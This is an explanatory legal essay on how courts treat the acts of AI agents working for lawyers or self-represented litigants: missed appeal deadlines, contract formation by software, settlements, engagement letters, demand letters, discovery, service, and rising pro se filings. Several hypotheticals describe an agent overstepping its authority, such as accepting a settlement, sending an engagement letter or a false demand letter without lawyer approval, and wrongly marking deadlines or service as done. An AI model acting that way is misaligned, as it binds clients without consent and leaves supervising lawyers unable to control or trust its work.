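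### A deadline worked out

Suppose the clerk of a federal trial court enters judgment against a client on Monday, November 2, 2026, in a case between two companies. The judgment is on a separate document, as the rules usually require. The lawyer forwards it to the firm's agent on Thursday, November 5, and asks it to request a new trial and protect the right to appeal. The agent mistakenly counts both deadlines from the day it received the email.

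| Step | Time allowed | Correct last day | Agent's last day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion for a new trial | 28 days after entry of judgment | Monday, November 30 | Thursday, December 3 |
| Notice of appeal | 30 days after entry of judgment | Wednesday, December 2 | Monday, December 7 |
| Motion for more time to appeal | 30 days after the appeal deadline | Monday, January 4, 2027 | Wednesday, January 6, 2027 |

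If a period ends on a Saturday, Sunday or legal holiday, it continues to the next working day. Thirty days after December 2 is New Year's Day, a Friday, so the last day to ask for more time is the following Monday. The agent correctly applied the same rule to move its own appeal date from Saturday, December 5, but it had counted from the wrong day.

The wrong new-trial date is the most dangerous error because judges cannot extend that deadline under Rule 6(b)(2). A motion for a new trial also restarts the time to appeal, but only if it is timely. If the lawyer had filed on November 30 and the judge had denied the motion on January 20, the client could have appealed until February 19. Instead, the agent files on December 3, a day after the time to appeal has run out, and wrongly marks the appeal deadline as suspended until the judge rules.

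If the judge rejects the motion on January 15 because it was filed late, the time to ask for an extension has passed by then, and the client has lost both the new trial and the appeal because of a three-day error. The opponent could have pointed out the problem in December but had good reason to wait until January 5.

A separate provision lets a judge reopen the time to appeal for a party who did not receive notice of the judgment within 21 days of its entry. It would not help this client, because the lawyer received the judgment in the first week. A court would probably find that the firm had received the notice even if only the agent had seen it.

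Lawyers miscalculated filing deadlines long before AI. In *Midwest Employers v. Williams* (1998), a lawyer added extra days for mailing to the deadline for a new-trial motion. Those days apply only to periods that run from service, and this one ran from entry of judgment, so the motion was late. The time to appeal expired while the motion was pending. The trial court granted an extension, but the Fifth Circuit overturned it.

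An agent may also use the wrong number of days. The period for a new-trial motion was ten days when the court decided *Midwest*, and it has been 28 since 2009. A model that learned procedure partly from old opinions could repeat the old figure. Here the mistake would only make the agent file early, but where a deadline has been shortened, the same mistake could make it file late. The agent should take each period from the current rule and show the lawyer which event it counted from.

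The deadline also depends on the kind of case. In a bankruptcy appeal, the notice is due 14 days after entry, which here would be November 16. If the agent wrongly assumed that the government was a party, it would allow 60 days and calculate a deadline of January 1, moved to January 4. The firm could still ask for more time on that day, but only if somebody realised that the notice was late.

A lawyer filing electronically usually has until midnight in the court's time zone, so an agent working for a California firm in a Florida case must file by 9 p.m. Pacific time. Research by the Federal Judicial Center, described in the Judicial Conference draft, found that lawyers filed nearly a third of responses in the district courts after 5 p.m. If an agent needs approval to file at that hour, a lawyer must be available to give it.

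A cautious lawyer could file the notice of appeal by December 2 even with a new-trial motion pending. If the motion is timely, the notice takes effect once the judge has ruled on it. If the motion turns out to be late, the notice has saved the appeal. But besides requiring a fee, filing the notice gives every other party at least 14 days to appeal too, and an opponent who was content with a partial victory might ask for more. A lawyer should make that choice with the client, and not leave it to an agent acting on a general instruction to protect deadlines.

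### When a judge may excuse the delay

A judge can extend the time to appeal for "excusable neglect or good cause". In *Pioneer Investment Services v. Brunswick Associates* (1993), the Supreme Court set out what judges should weigh when deciding whether neglect is excusable:

- the danger of prejudice to the other side;
- the length of the delay and its effect on the case;
- the reason for the delay, including whether the late party could reasonably have controlled it;
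- whether the late party acted in good faith.

The creditors in *Pioneer* missed a deadline for filing claims in a bankruptcy. The Court excused them largely because the notice of the deadline was ambiguous, and gave little weight to the upheaval in their lawyer's practice. It also considered the neglect of the creditors and their lawyer together, so a client is not excused just because the lawyer was the one at fault.

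The closest precedent for an agent's mistake is the Ninth Circuit's *Pincay v. Andrews* (2004). Two jockeys won a judgment against their former financial managers on July 3, 2002. A paralegal who calculated deadlines at the managers' law firm mistakenly applied the 60-day period for government cases. The lawyer relied on the paralegal and did not check the rule. The firm discovered the mistake when the jockeys treated the judgment as final in a related bankruptcy. According to an earlier Ninth Circuit opinion in the case, the managers filed their notice of appeal on August 27, 25 days late.

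The trial judge excused the delay. A majority of a three-judge appeal panel then held that a lawyer who leaves this task to a paralegal can never have an excuse. A panel of 11 judges reheard the case and restored the extension. The majority called the misreading "egregious" and the lawyer negligent, but rejected any fixed rule against delegation or against a particular type of carelessness. It left the decision to the trial judge, and added that it would have had difficulty overturning a refusal to extend the deadline.

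Three judges dissented. Judge Kozinski argued that a mistake too basic for a competent lawyer "can't become excusable" because the lawyer gave the task to someone else. He expected excusing such errors to encourage more delegation and more errors. That objection is stronger for AI agents than it was for paralegals, because a firm can hand its whole calendar to software for much less than a paralegal's salary. The majority had accepted delegation partly because trained specialists may calculate deadlines more accurately than lawyers who each work out their own. To rely on that reasoning, a firm would need evidence that its agent is accurate too.

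No court appears to have applied *Pioneer* to an AI agent. Suppose the firm in the worked example discovers the error on December 7, files the notice that day and asks for an extension. The delay is five days, the opponent has probably not relied on the judgment and nobody acted in bad faith. Only the reason for the delay counts against the firm, since any lawyer could have read the rule. In California, which is in the Ninth Circuit, a trial judge could grant or refuse the extension, and the appeals court would probably uphold either decision.

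In Florida the client would have a much weaker case. *Pincay* quotes the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, as holding in 1997 that a lawyer's misunderstanding of the law "cannot constitute excusable neglect". The Seventh Circuit was almost as strict in *Prizevoits v. Indiana Bell* (1996). The lawyer in that case missed the deadline for a motion to change a judgment and asked for more time, which the judge could not give. The deadline to appeal passed in the meantime, and the appeals court refused to excuse the lawyer for missing it. Some state courts are stricter still. California's state courts, unlike the federal courts there, generally cannot extend the time to appeal because of a mistake.

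A firm could argue that the agent's error was a technical failure rather than a misunderstanding of the law. That argument would be reasonable if a tested calendar had stopped working for an hour on the last day. It would be weak if the agent had counted from the wrong event, because a lawyer who misreads the rule makes the same mistake. In *Pincay*, Judge Berzon thought that having a system for preventing errors, even one that failed, counted slightly in the firm's favour, compared with a lawyer who let court orders pile up unread. Records showing that the firm had tested the agent and checked its dates would support this argument.

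Confusion about who should act is another likely problem. In *Pratt v. McCarthy* (1988, on Leagle), a prisoner's lawyers misunderstood which of them would file the notice of appeal, and the Ninth Circuit refused to excuse them. That decision predates *Pioneer*, and a court might be more flexible now. A lawyer and an agent could easily repeat the misunderstanding if a finished notice is waiting for the lawyer's approval while the lawyer assumes the agent has filed it.

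A lawyer may keep their licence and still be unable to save the client's deadline. Law360's *Fla. High Court Finds No Atty Misconduct Over PACER Snafu* reports that the Florida Supreme Court cleared a lawyer accused of lying about why he had missed a hearing. The court found that he might have been "sincerely confused" about why the federal system had not notified him. That finding concerned his honesty. A judge deciding whether to excuse a late appeal would also consider the delay and its cause.

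### When no excuse is enough

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Bowles v. Russell* (2007) arose from a judge's mistake about a deadline. Keith Bowles, an Ohio prisoner, had missed the 30-day deadline to appeal a federal decision that upheld his murder conviction. On February 10, 2004, the trial judge reopened the time to appeal and gave him 17 days, until February 27, although the law allows 14 in that situation. Bowles filed on February 26, two days after the correct deadline.

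The Court held, five to four, that the appeals court had no power to hear his appeal. Congress had set the limit by statute, and the majority reasoned that judges cannot make exceptions to a limit on their own jurisdiction. To show how strictly the Court treated its own deadlines, the majority noted in a footnote that the clerk had refused a petition from another prisoner, Ryan Dickson, because it arrived one day late. The state executed Dickson in April 2007 before any of the justices had seen his petition.

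Justice Souter, dissenting, called the treatment of Bowles "intolerable". He argued that a lawyer should be able to rely on a date in a judge's order, and that checking this date would have meant finding out when the clerk entered the order. The original judgment against Bowles was dated July 10 but did not reach the docket until July 28. The majority's rule is still the law, though the dissent is persuasive on fairness.

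An agent that copied the judge's date would have lost the appeal, just as the lawyer did. An agent that calculated every deadline from the rule and the docket, and warned the lawyer when its date differed from the order's, could have saved the appeal. Software is well suited to this check because it can repeat the calculation for every order. When the two dates conflict, the lawyer should use the earlier one.

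In *Hamer v. Neighborhood Housing Services* (2017), the U.S. Supreme Court confined this strict treatment to appeal limits that Congress has put in a statute. If a limit appears only in a court rule, an opponent who does not object in time may lose the right to do so. The 30-day limit for an ordinary civil appeal is in a statute, so an opponent's failure to object does not save a late appeal. Courthouse News reports that the Ninth Circuit voted 6–5 in *Washington v. Ryan* to let a judgment be entered again so that a prisoner could appeal. The majority said that only a handful of cases had ever justified this, so firms should not rely on it.

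### When the client bears the lawyer's mistake

Clients often had no part in these errors. The leading case on why they still bear the consequences is *Link v. Wabash Railroad* (1962). William Link's lawsuit against the railroad over a collision was six years old when his lawyer missed a conference with the judge. The lawyer had telephoned that morning to say he was busy with another case. The judge dismissed the lawsuit the same day, and the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal four to three.

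The majority reasoned that Link had chosen his lawyer and could not avoid the consequences of what this "freely selected agent" did or failed to do. Otherwise, the railroad would have suffered for the other side's neglect. Justice Black, dissenting, thought it unfair to punish a client who had done nothing wrong.

A client whose case ended because of an AI agent is unlikely to succeed by arguing that she chose the lawyer and not the software. Courts hold clients to the results of work by paralegals and calendar clerks, whom clients do not choose either. The argument might be slightly stronger if the lawyer had promised to handle the case personally.

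The client has a better argument if her lawyer abandoned her. In *Maples v. Thomas* (2012), two lawyers for an Alabama death row prisoner left their firm without telling him or the court. The firm's mailroom sent back the court's notices unopened, and the time to appeal ran out. The Supreme Court held that lawyers who had abandoned their client no longer acted for him, so their failure did not bar his claim in federal court. The Ninth Circuit has also reopened a default judgment because a lawyer's gross negligence amounted to abandonment.

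Something similar could happen if a firm left an agent to run a departed lawyer's cases. The agent might answer routine emails and acknowledge notices for weeks, so that neither the client nor the court realised that no lawyer was responsible. Under these decisions, that client might have a better chance of having a missed deadline excused than one whose lawyer had supervised the agent and made an ordinary mistake. But abandonment does not excuse every missed deadline, and *Bowles* makes relief unlikely if Congress has set the time for an appeal.

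### The wrong divorce

An agent could easily repeat the mistake in the High Court of Justice's *Williams v Williams* (2024). On October 3, 2023, someone at the London law firm Vardags used the English courts' online divorce portal to apply for a client's final order, which ends a marriage. The person opened the wrong file and applied in the case of another client, Mrs Williams, who had not told the firm to do so. She and her husband were still arguing about money. The application went in at 5:14 p.m., and the system granted the order at 5:35 p.m.

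The solicitors discovered the mistake two days later and, without formally notifying the husband, asked the court to cancel the order. A deputy judge tried to set the divorce aside without a hearing, but that order was invalid because the husband had not had a proper chance to respond. For months he did not know whether he was married. An agent that discovers its own error could make things worse by rushing to file a correction, so it should stop and tell a lawyer.

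Sir Andrew McFarlane, then head of the Family Division, left the divorce in place. The wife was entitled to apply for it, her solicitors had general authority to act for her, and the court could accept their application as hers. He found no earlier case in which a court had undone a final divorce after a procedurally correct application. Everyone, including a future spouse, must be able to rely on such an order. He would not have cancelled this one even if he had the power to do so. The husband's barrister suggested that the wife's remedy, if any, was to sue her solicitors.

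An English court would probably reach the same result if an agent had opened the wrong file through the firm's account. The portal would still show an application from solicitors with authority to act, and the husband and the public would have the same interest in certainty. The firm could argue that no human had intended to end this marriage, but that was also true in *Williams*.

The divorce decision should not be applied to every mistaken click, because a divorce changes a person's legal status, which judges protect more firmly than a timetable for exchanging documents. The judgment quotes *Tibbles v SIG* (2012) on ordinary procedural orders, which a court may change if someone misstated the facts or circumstances have since changed. In an American federal court, a lawyer whose agent filed without authorization could also argue that the paper was unsigned, but striking the paper would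 not automatically cancel an order that the judge had already made because of it.

The wife's barrister had described the error as clicking the wrong button, but the judge pointed out that the user had passed through several screens showing the parties' names, including one that asked for confirmation. An agent can also pass through such screens unless it compares the names with its instructions. The judge also noted that a person handling their own divorce could not have made this mistake, because their login opens only one case. A firm could restrict an agent in the same way by giving it access to only one client's case for each task. The agent could still file the wrong paper, but not in another client's case.

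## Agreements, letters and service outside the courtroom

A court filing appears on the docket, but the only record of many other binding acts is an email. Two lawyers can settle a lawsuit by exchanging two emails, and a firm can take on a client by sending one. If an AI agent sent the email, a judge would have to decide whether sending it counts as the lawyer's act and, for a settlement, whether the lawyer had authority to bind the client.

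### Contracts made by software

The main American law on software that makes contracts is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), a 1999 model statute from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. Forty-nine states have adopted it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, and Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* identifies New York as the exception. UETA applies only if both sides have agreed to deal electronically, but a court can infer that agreement from their conduct, such as negotiating by email.

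Under section 14, the "electronic agents" of two parties can form a contract even if no individual "was aware of or reviewed" what the programs did or the terms they reached. A program can also form a contract with a human on the other side. An electronic agent is any program used to start an action or answer a message without human review, which includes an AI agent with a mailbox. According to the official comments, the intention a contract needs "flows from the programing and use of the machine", so a firm cannot escape a contract just because nobody there meant to make it.

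Section 9 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act attributes an electronic message or signature to a person if it was that person's act. The Act's comments extend this to acts of the person's electronic agent, which they call a "tool". One example in the comments is a computer that orders goods in its owner's name when stock runs low. The drafters mostly had such preset programs in mind, but they foresaw that AI might produce agents able "to act autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent.

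The stock computer orders what its owner told it to order, but an AI agent told to "wrap up this dispute" may choose terms that nobody at the firm considered. Under Section 14, the firm still cannot object that no human reviewed those terms. Ordinary contract law governs other objections, so a court could find that the other side had no reason to take a bizarre message as a serious offer.

The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, in Title 15 of the U.S. Code (2023), has a similar but more cautious provision. A court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act leaves that question to other law. It also excludes pleadings, briefs and other writings that must be signed for court proceedings, so it cannot validate an agent's signature on a court paper.

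Both statutes define an electronic signature as something a person adopts with the intent to sign, so software can apply a lawyer's signature but has none of its own. Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* describes a lawsuit in which the plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT "signed" contracts promising to tell her the truth and assured her that E-SIGN made the signature binding. To enforce those contracts, she would presumably have to show that the signature was OpenAI's.

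A court in Hangzhou, China, rejected a comparable claim. A chatbot had invented a university campus and promised a user 100,000 yuan, about $14,000, if the information proved false. City News Service's *AI chatbot promised user US$14,000* reports that the court did not treat the promise as the developer's offer, because AI cannot make legally recognised expressions of intent. An American court applying UETA could not rely on that reason alone, because under the statute the intent that matters is that of whoever uses the software. It might well reach the same result, since few users could reasonably believe that a developer was offering to pay for its chatbot's mistakes.

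### When the software makes a mistake

Section 10 of UETA covers changes and errors in messages between the parties. Suppose two firms agree to write every settlement figure in both numerals and words, and to compare them on receipt. The defendant's system adds a zero when sending an offer, so the message reads "$150,000 (fifteen thousand dollars)". If the plaintiff's firm accepts without comparing the two figures, the defendant may avoid the effect of the message, because it followed the agreed procedure and the plaintiff's firm did not.

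Another part of section 10 protects a person who makes an error when using someone else's software. A tenant who types $5,000 instead of $500 into a landlord's settlement chatbot, and gets no chance to correct it, can escape the agreement if she reports the error promptly, returns anything she received and has taken no benefit from it. The landlord cannot remove this protection by contract, but can add a confirmation screen that gives her a chance to correct the error.

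The landlord gets no such protection if its own chatbot makes the error. Under the comments, this is a "system error", governed by the general law of mistake unless an agreed procedure applies. Relief is harder to get under that law. A party can usually avoid a contract for its own mistake only if the mistake concerned a basic assumption and seriously affected the bargain, and the party did not bear the risk of it. In addition, either enforcement must be unconscionable, or the other side must have caused the mistake or had reason to know of it. An offer of $1.5 million for a $15,000 claim should make any lawyer suspect a mistake, but an offer of $18,000 would not.

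In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led programs to trade at about 250 times the market rate. Singapore's Court of Appeal asked what the programmer of the profiting trader's software had known, and refused to treat the trades as void for mistake. This approach suits a program with fixed rules, but if an AI agent composes its own offers, a court might have to look instead at what the lawyer who instructed it knew.

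### Accepting a settlement offer

An email can be the law firm's act without binding the firm's client, because agency law limits when a lawyer can act for a client. A lawyer has actual authority to do something if the client's words or conduct reasonably lead the lawyer to believe that the client wants it done. Apparent authority depends on the other side reasonably believing, because of something the client said or did, that the lawyer has permission. A lawyer therefore cannot create apparent authority merely by claiming to have it.

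Hiring a lawyer usually gives the lawyer authority over matters such as scheduling, but under ABA Model Rule 1.2(a) the client decides whether to settle. The claim belongs to the client, and a settlement normally ends it. In *Fennell v. TLB Kent* (1989), the Second Circuit held that a plaintiff had not given his lawyers apparent authority to settle for $10,000 merely by hiring them and knowing they were discussing settlement. Florida courts require "clear and unequivocal" authority from the client. In Georgia, by contrast, the opposing party can generally enforce a settlement the lawyer agreed to, unless that party knew the client had limited the lawyer's authority.

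Suppose an insurer offers an injured cyclist $40,000, and her lawyer's AI agent replies, "We accept." If she had told the lawyer to take anything above $35,000, the email probably binds her, and she cannot withdraw just because she has changed her mind. If she had refused to take less than $60,000, the email should not bind her in Florida, but in Georgia it probably would, and she would have to sue her lawyer for the difference. Even where the email does not bind her, the lawyer may have to compensate the insurer for losses caused by the false claim of authority to settle.

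The lawyer should repudiate an unauthorized acceptance immediately and return any payment. A client who learns about the settlement and keeps the money has usually approved it.

In New York, an out-of-court settlement of a pending case generally needs a signed writing. In *Matter of Philadelphia Insurance Indemnity Co. v. Kendall* (2021), a state appeals court held that a lawyer's email can meet this requirement without a typed name if the lawyer sends it intending to communicate the acceptance. If an AI agent sends the email, the lawyer may not have intended that.

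An offer is easier to take back than an acceptance. *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* (Hughes, 2026) describes a car dealer that revoked its chatbot's offer because it was too good. Contract law generally allows this until the customer accepts. But a counteroffer ordinarily ends the offer it answers. If the cyclist's agent responds to the insurer's $40,000 offer by asking for $45,000, her lawyer can withdraw that request, but the insurer no longer has to honour its offer.

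### Whether software can be a legal agent

If the AI agent were the lawyer's agent in the legal sense, the lawyer could argue that it had exceeded its authority. This argument is difficult to make because agency is usually defined as a consensual relationship between one "person" and another. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) quotes this definition from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American case law.

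Deborah DeMott, who was responsible for drafting that Restatement, considers an AI agent an instrument, not a legal agent. Mik (2026) agrees in *A Warning on Agentic AI*, a review of DeMott's article. A legal agent owes duties to the principal and must pay for losses it causes, while software has no legal capacity to do either.

In the Ninth Circuit's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026), Amazon tried to stop Perplexity's AI assistant from shopping on its site for customers. The court called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", and found that the customer, not Perplexity, had probably accessed Amazon's computers. By analogy, an agent's email would be the act of the law firm that used it, not the vendor's. The analogy is limited because the court was interpreting a computer-hacking statute at an early stage of the case. It also acknowledged "little to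 no existing caselaw" on responsibility for AI agents.

DeMott nevertheless thinks apparent authority could help when a company presents software to outsiders as acting for it. Mik doubts this because the doctrine assumes the outsider sees two entities, and a customer may not distinguish a company from its chatbot. A Canadian tribunal took a similar view in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), after the airline's chatbot misinformed a customer. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies*, the tribunal called the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars.

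Whether agency law or ordinary contract law is the better fit for legal email may depend on who appears to have sent the message. If an acceptance comes from the lawyer's account, in the lawyer's name, the opponent sees only the lawyer as the sender. If it comes from "Scheduling Assistant", and the firm has said in writing that the assistant cannot discuss settlement, the opponent can hardly claim to have reasonably relied on it. Such a notice takes almost no effort and should help whichever law a court applies.

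Agency law can also be useful where it does not apply directly. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) uses it to analyse the problems of delegating work to AI. Desai and Riedl treat it as a list of harms to avoid, then look for limits that engineers can build into software. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that technical credentials can show that software had permission to use a system, but not what legal authority it had. An agent's access to a lawyer's mailbox, for example, is not evidence that the client agreed to settle.

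### Sending an engagement letter

A firm can take on duties to a client without intending to. In the Oregon State Bar's example, an AI agent told to sign up a client creates other agents to collect her information, draft an engagement letter and enter her details in the firm's system. One of them sends the letter without consulting the lawyer.

In Oregon, a lawyer-client relationship depends on the client's reasonable belief that she has a lawyer, and an engagement letter from a law firm gives her strong grounds for that belief. The letter therefore probably binds the firm, which owes her competence, diligence and communication. She can usually end the relationship at any time. The firm can usually withdraw too, but it must give reasonable notice and protect her interests, and it cannot undo a conflict of interest by dropping her. If she is suing one of the firm's existing clients, the firm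 may have to stop representing both.

The mistake can be expensive if it leads someone to miss the deadline to sue. In *Togstad v. Vesely, Otto, Miller & Keefe* (1980), a woman asked a Minnesota lawyer about her husband's medical treatment. He told her he did not think she had a case and did not mention the two-year time limit. She did not consult another lawyer for more than a year, and the time to sue ran out. The state's supreme court upheld an award of about $650,000 against the firm, although the lawyer thought he had never taken the case. A person with an engagement letter would have even less reason to look for another lawyer.

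The Oregon State Bar recommends clear disclaimers and an automatic alert to a lawyer, who should promptly check whether a lawyer-client relationship has formed and tell the person if the firm will not represent her. Trained staff can do the check. Even if no relationship has formed, the firm must protect what she disclosed, and that information may prevent the firm from representing her opponent.

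### Sending a false demand letter

Suppose an AI agent working for a landlord's lawyer writes to a former tenant, demanding $3,000 and falsely stating that a court has found her liable. The letter does not oblige her to pay, and it creates a contract only if it offers terms that she accepts. But the lawyer may be liable for the false statement.

ABA Model Rule 4.1 bars a lawyer from knowingly making a false statement of material fact to a third person. A lawyer who never saw the letter may not have broken that rule, but leaving the false statement uncorrected after discovering it would be much harder to defend.

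The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act is stricter because it generally does not require proof that the lawyer knew a statement was false. It applies to lawyers who regularly collect consumer debts, including unpaid rent. The lawyer has a defence if the error was unintentional and occurred despite procedures reasonably designed to prevent it. A firm that never tested its agent would struggle to show that it had such procedures.

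An otherwise accurate letter can break this law if it misrepresents a lawyer's involvement. In *Clomon v. Jackson* (1993), a collection agency sent mass-produced letters with a lawyer's signature. The lawyer had approved the form letters but had not reviewed the debtors' files. The Second Circuit held that the letters were misleading because they implied that a lawyer had considered each case. An agent that sends demands in a lawyer's name could create the same problem.

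The landlord may also be liable if the tenant relied on the statement, since principals are often liable for misrepresentations made on their behalf. Blaming the software is unlikely to help. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that a German appeals court held a medical practice liable for its website chatbot's false statements and rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party. The lawyer can correct the letter and refund any payment, which may reduce the damages but does not undo the violation.

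### Serving discovery responses

In discovery, the parties to a lawsuit exchange information before trial. Federal Rule 26(g), which applies to discovery papers in place of Rule 11, requires a lawyer of record, or a party without a lawyer, to sign every discovery response. The signer certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that the response is consistent with the rules, has no improper purpose and is not unreasonable.

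Parties ordinarily do not file discovery responses unless they need them in court. An agent would email the responses to the opponent, so the rule that treats an authorized filing through an e-filing account as a signature does not apply. If the lawyer approved the exact response and told the agent to add a signature, the signature is probably valid. If nobody approved it, the opponent may ignore the response until a lawyer signs it, and the court must strike it on the same terms as an unsigned court filing.

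A missing signature is most dangerous on a response to requests for admission, which ask a party to admit specific facts. Under Rule 36, a party who doesn't serve a signed answer or objection within 30 days admits the fact, unless the parties or the court have changed the deadline. Suppose the cyclist's opponent asks her to admit that she ran a red light. If her agent emails an unsigned denial on the last day, the opponent can argue that she has admitted it. An admission would bind her for that case unless the judge allowed her to withdraw it.

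Interrogatories are written questions that the client must answer under oath, so neither the agent nor the lawyer can sign the answers for her. A lawyer who discovers an error in most discovery responses can, and often must, correct it. But if the lawyer signed without a reasonable inquiry, the court must sanction the lawyer, the client or both unless there was substantial justification. Rule 11's 21-day period for withdrawing a paper does not apply.

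An agent may also send the opponent confidential communications between lawyer and client. The firm can demand them back, and under Federal Rule of Evidence 502(b) they stay privileged if the disclosure was inadvertent and the firm took reasonable steps to prevent and correct it. The rule's drafters noted that screening with advanced software may count as reasonable steps. That note helps a firm that tested its screening software, but it probably doesn't help a firm that let an agent email whole folders without screening them.

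### Serving a summons and later papers

Federal Rule 4 requires an adult who is not a party to the case to deliver the summons, the court's formal notice to a defendant. An agent that only emails the summons and complaint has therefore ordinarily not served the defendant, even if she reads them. The plaintiff has 90 days from filing to complete service. After that, the judge must allow more time if there was good cause for the delay, and otherwise must either dismiss the case without prejudice or set a new deadline. If the agent wrongly marks service as complete and nobody checks, the time to sue may expire before the plaintiff can refile.

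An agent can do more if the defendant cooperates, because Rule 4(d) lets a plaintiff send a request to waive formal service. A defendant in the United States who agrees has 60 days from the date of the request to answer, instead of 21 days from service. A defendant's agent that returned the waiver without permission would give up the defendant's objections to how the plaintiff served the papers, but not objections to the court's power over the defendant.

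Under Rule 5, an agent can serve most later papers by filing them through the court's system, but it can serve them by ordinary email only if the recipient has consented in writing. Service is complete when the sender files or sends the paper, so a lawyer cannot cancel it by asking the opponent to delete the email. If a party has a lawyer, the agent must ordinarily serve the lawyer, even if the client's address is easier to find.

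Electronic service is not effective if the sender "learns that it did not reach" the recipient. Suppose a firm's message bounces and only its AI agent reads the notice. Agency law generally treats a principal as knowing important facts that an agent learns on the job, and DeMott suggests that applying this to AI could simplify litigation. Mik objects that the doctrine concerns knowledge in human minds. On that view, the firm could argue that nobody there had learned of the failure, even though the notice was in its own mailbox, but a judge would probably be unsympathetic.

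## When no lawyer stands behind the agent

Suppose the woman in Tampa cannot afford the bankruptcy firm and subscribes to an AI agent that a company sells directly to the public. Without a lawyer, she is a self-represented litigant, which American courts also call a pro se litigant. She signs her own papers, and under Rule 11 and its bankruptcy counterpart her signature certifies the same four things as a lawyer's. Judges expect less legal research from a layperson, but she still has to make a reasonable inquiry.

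Florida's certification rule and New York's model rule on AI also apply to litigants without lawyers. *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a standing order from one judge in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, requires every filer to certify that a human has reviewed any AI-drafted language. The reviewer need not be the filer, so a litigant could ask a legal aid volunteer to do it.

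Other safeguards depend on having a lawyer. A self-represented litigant has no licence to lose, nobody has a duty under Rule 5.3 to supervise her agent, and no malpractice insurer will pay if the agent misses a deadline. A judge can still fine her, order her to pay the other side's costs, dismiss her case or restrict her filings.

A self-represented litigant may also have no e-filing account. The federal rules let her file electronically only if a court order or local rule allows it, and some courts still require paper. An agent can prepare a paper filing, but she has to sign it and take or mail it to the court. These steps give her a chance to stop the filing, though they weren't designed as a safeguard against AI. But many state courts already let self-represented litigants file online, and an agent with her password could file there as easily as it could for a law firm.

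### What the complaint study measured

The figures Williams cites on AI-written complaints come from *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026). Shah and Levy drew 1,600 federal civil complaints, 200 from each year between 2019 and 2026, from CourtListener, a public archive of court papers. They chose each one by picking a random day and then a random case from that day. They removed the court's standard header and ran the text through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. They counted a complaint as AI-written if Pangram gave any probability above zero that it was.

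Out of 200 complaints from each period, Pangram flagged 2 from 2023, 7 from 2024, 21 from 2025 and 36 (18%) from early 2026. Given the sample size, the true share for early 2026 could plausibly be between 13% and 24%.

Pangram seems to raise few false alarms. It flagged only one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, nearly all of which predate ChatGPT. Shah and Levy take the rate at which Pangram misses AI text from an earlier evaluation, which put it between 0.5% and 3.8%. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that this evaluation did not use legal documents and that detectors do worse on paraphrased or partly human text. The objection is fair, but the older complaints already test for false alarms on legal writing, so it mainly concerns missed AI text, which suggests that 18% is too low.

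The sample includes complaints by lawyers, so Georgetown Law is wrong to describe it as self-represented filings. Lawyers' complaints are probably overrepresented, because many of the people who upload papers to the archive are lawyers, journalists and researchers. The study therefore does not show what share of self-represented litigants use AI. It also provides no evidence about agents, because the wording of a complaint cannot show whether a person or a program submitted it.

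### More cases, and more papers in each

Shah and Levy also counted federal civil cases, leaving out prisoners' suits and mass litigation. Self-represented litigants accounted for about 11% of these cases for nearly two decades and 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. Their cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490, while the number of cases with lawyers on both sides stayed roughly level.

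The timing and type of case both fit the spread of AI. The increase came mostly in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where much of the work is writing a clear account of the facts, and hardly at all in patent or securities cases. Because everyone gained access to chatbots at about the same time, the researchers had no comparison group, and they do not claim to have proved that AI caused the increase.

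Georgetown Law proposes other causes, including household debt and the federal government's retreat from enforcing consumer and civil rights law. Debt is the weaker explanation, at least where it leads to people being sued, because the number of self-represented defendants fell slightly while the number of self-represented plaintiffs nearly doubled, to 39,167. People might well bring more lawsuits themselves if federal agencies stopped bringing them, and the study cannot rule that out.

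Local events can also distort the totals. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork* reports that self-represented filings in Vermont rose from about 45 a year to more than 1,100, nearly all of them petitions over delayed immigration decisions. Shah and Levy found that leaving Vermont out did not change their main results.

The average number of docket entries in the first 180 days of a self-represented case also rose, from 16.9 before late 2022 to 23.3 by the second quarter of 2025. The average for cases with lawyers rose from 18.2 to 22.5. Entries include judges' orders as well as the parties' papers, so they are a rough measure of a court's workload. With more cases and more entries per case, self-represented litigation generated about two and a half times as many entries per court as before.

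An agent could quickly increase the number of motions people file without a lawyer. A plaintiff pays $405 to open a federal civil case but usually pays nothing to file a motion in it. The main limit on how many motions people file has been the time it takes to write them, and an agent removes most of that limit.

### Small fines and filing bans

Judges have mostly responded to fabricated citations from self-represented litigants with warnings and small fines. Bloomberg Law's *Pro Se Workers' AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* (2026) describes the case of Oscar Brownfield, a substitute teacher and wrestling coach who sued an Oklahoma school district. His motion to sanction the district's lawyers, whom he accused of knowingly making false claims, cited fictitious cases. The district wanted $7,000 for its lawyers' time on the motion, but in March 2026 a magistrate judge fined Brownfield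 $500 and warned of a more severe sanction next time.

Brownfield had paid $1,800 for a certificate course on AI hallucination and ethics before the judge fined him. One case is weak evidence about training, but a rule that only required litigants to take a course would not have prevented this error.

New York's state judges have been similarly lenient. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) counted at least 13 cases in a year in which judges addressed false citations or similar errors, six of them involving self-represented litigants. It found no large fines against nonlawyers. Leniency seems right for a first mistake by someone who did not know that a chatbot could invent a case. But it leaves the opponent to pay for most of the checking, and a small fine may not stop someone determined to continue.

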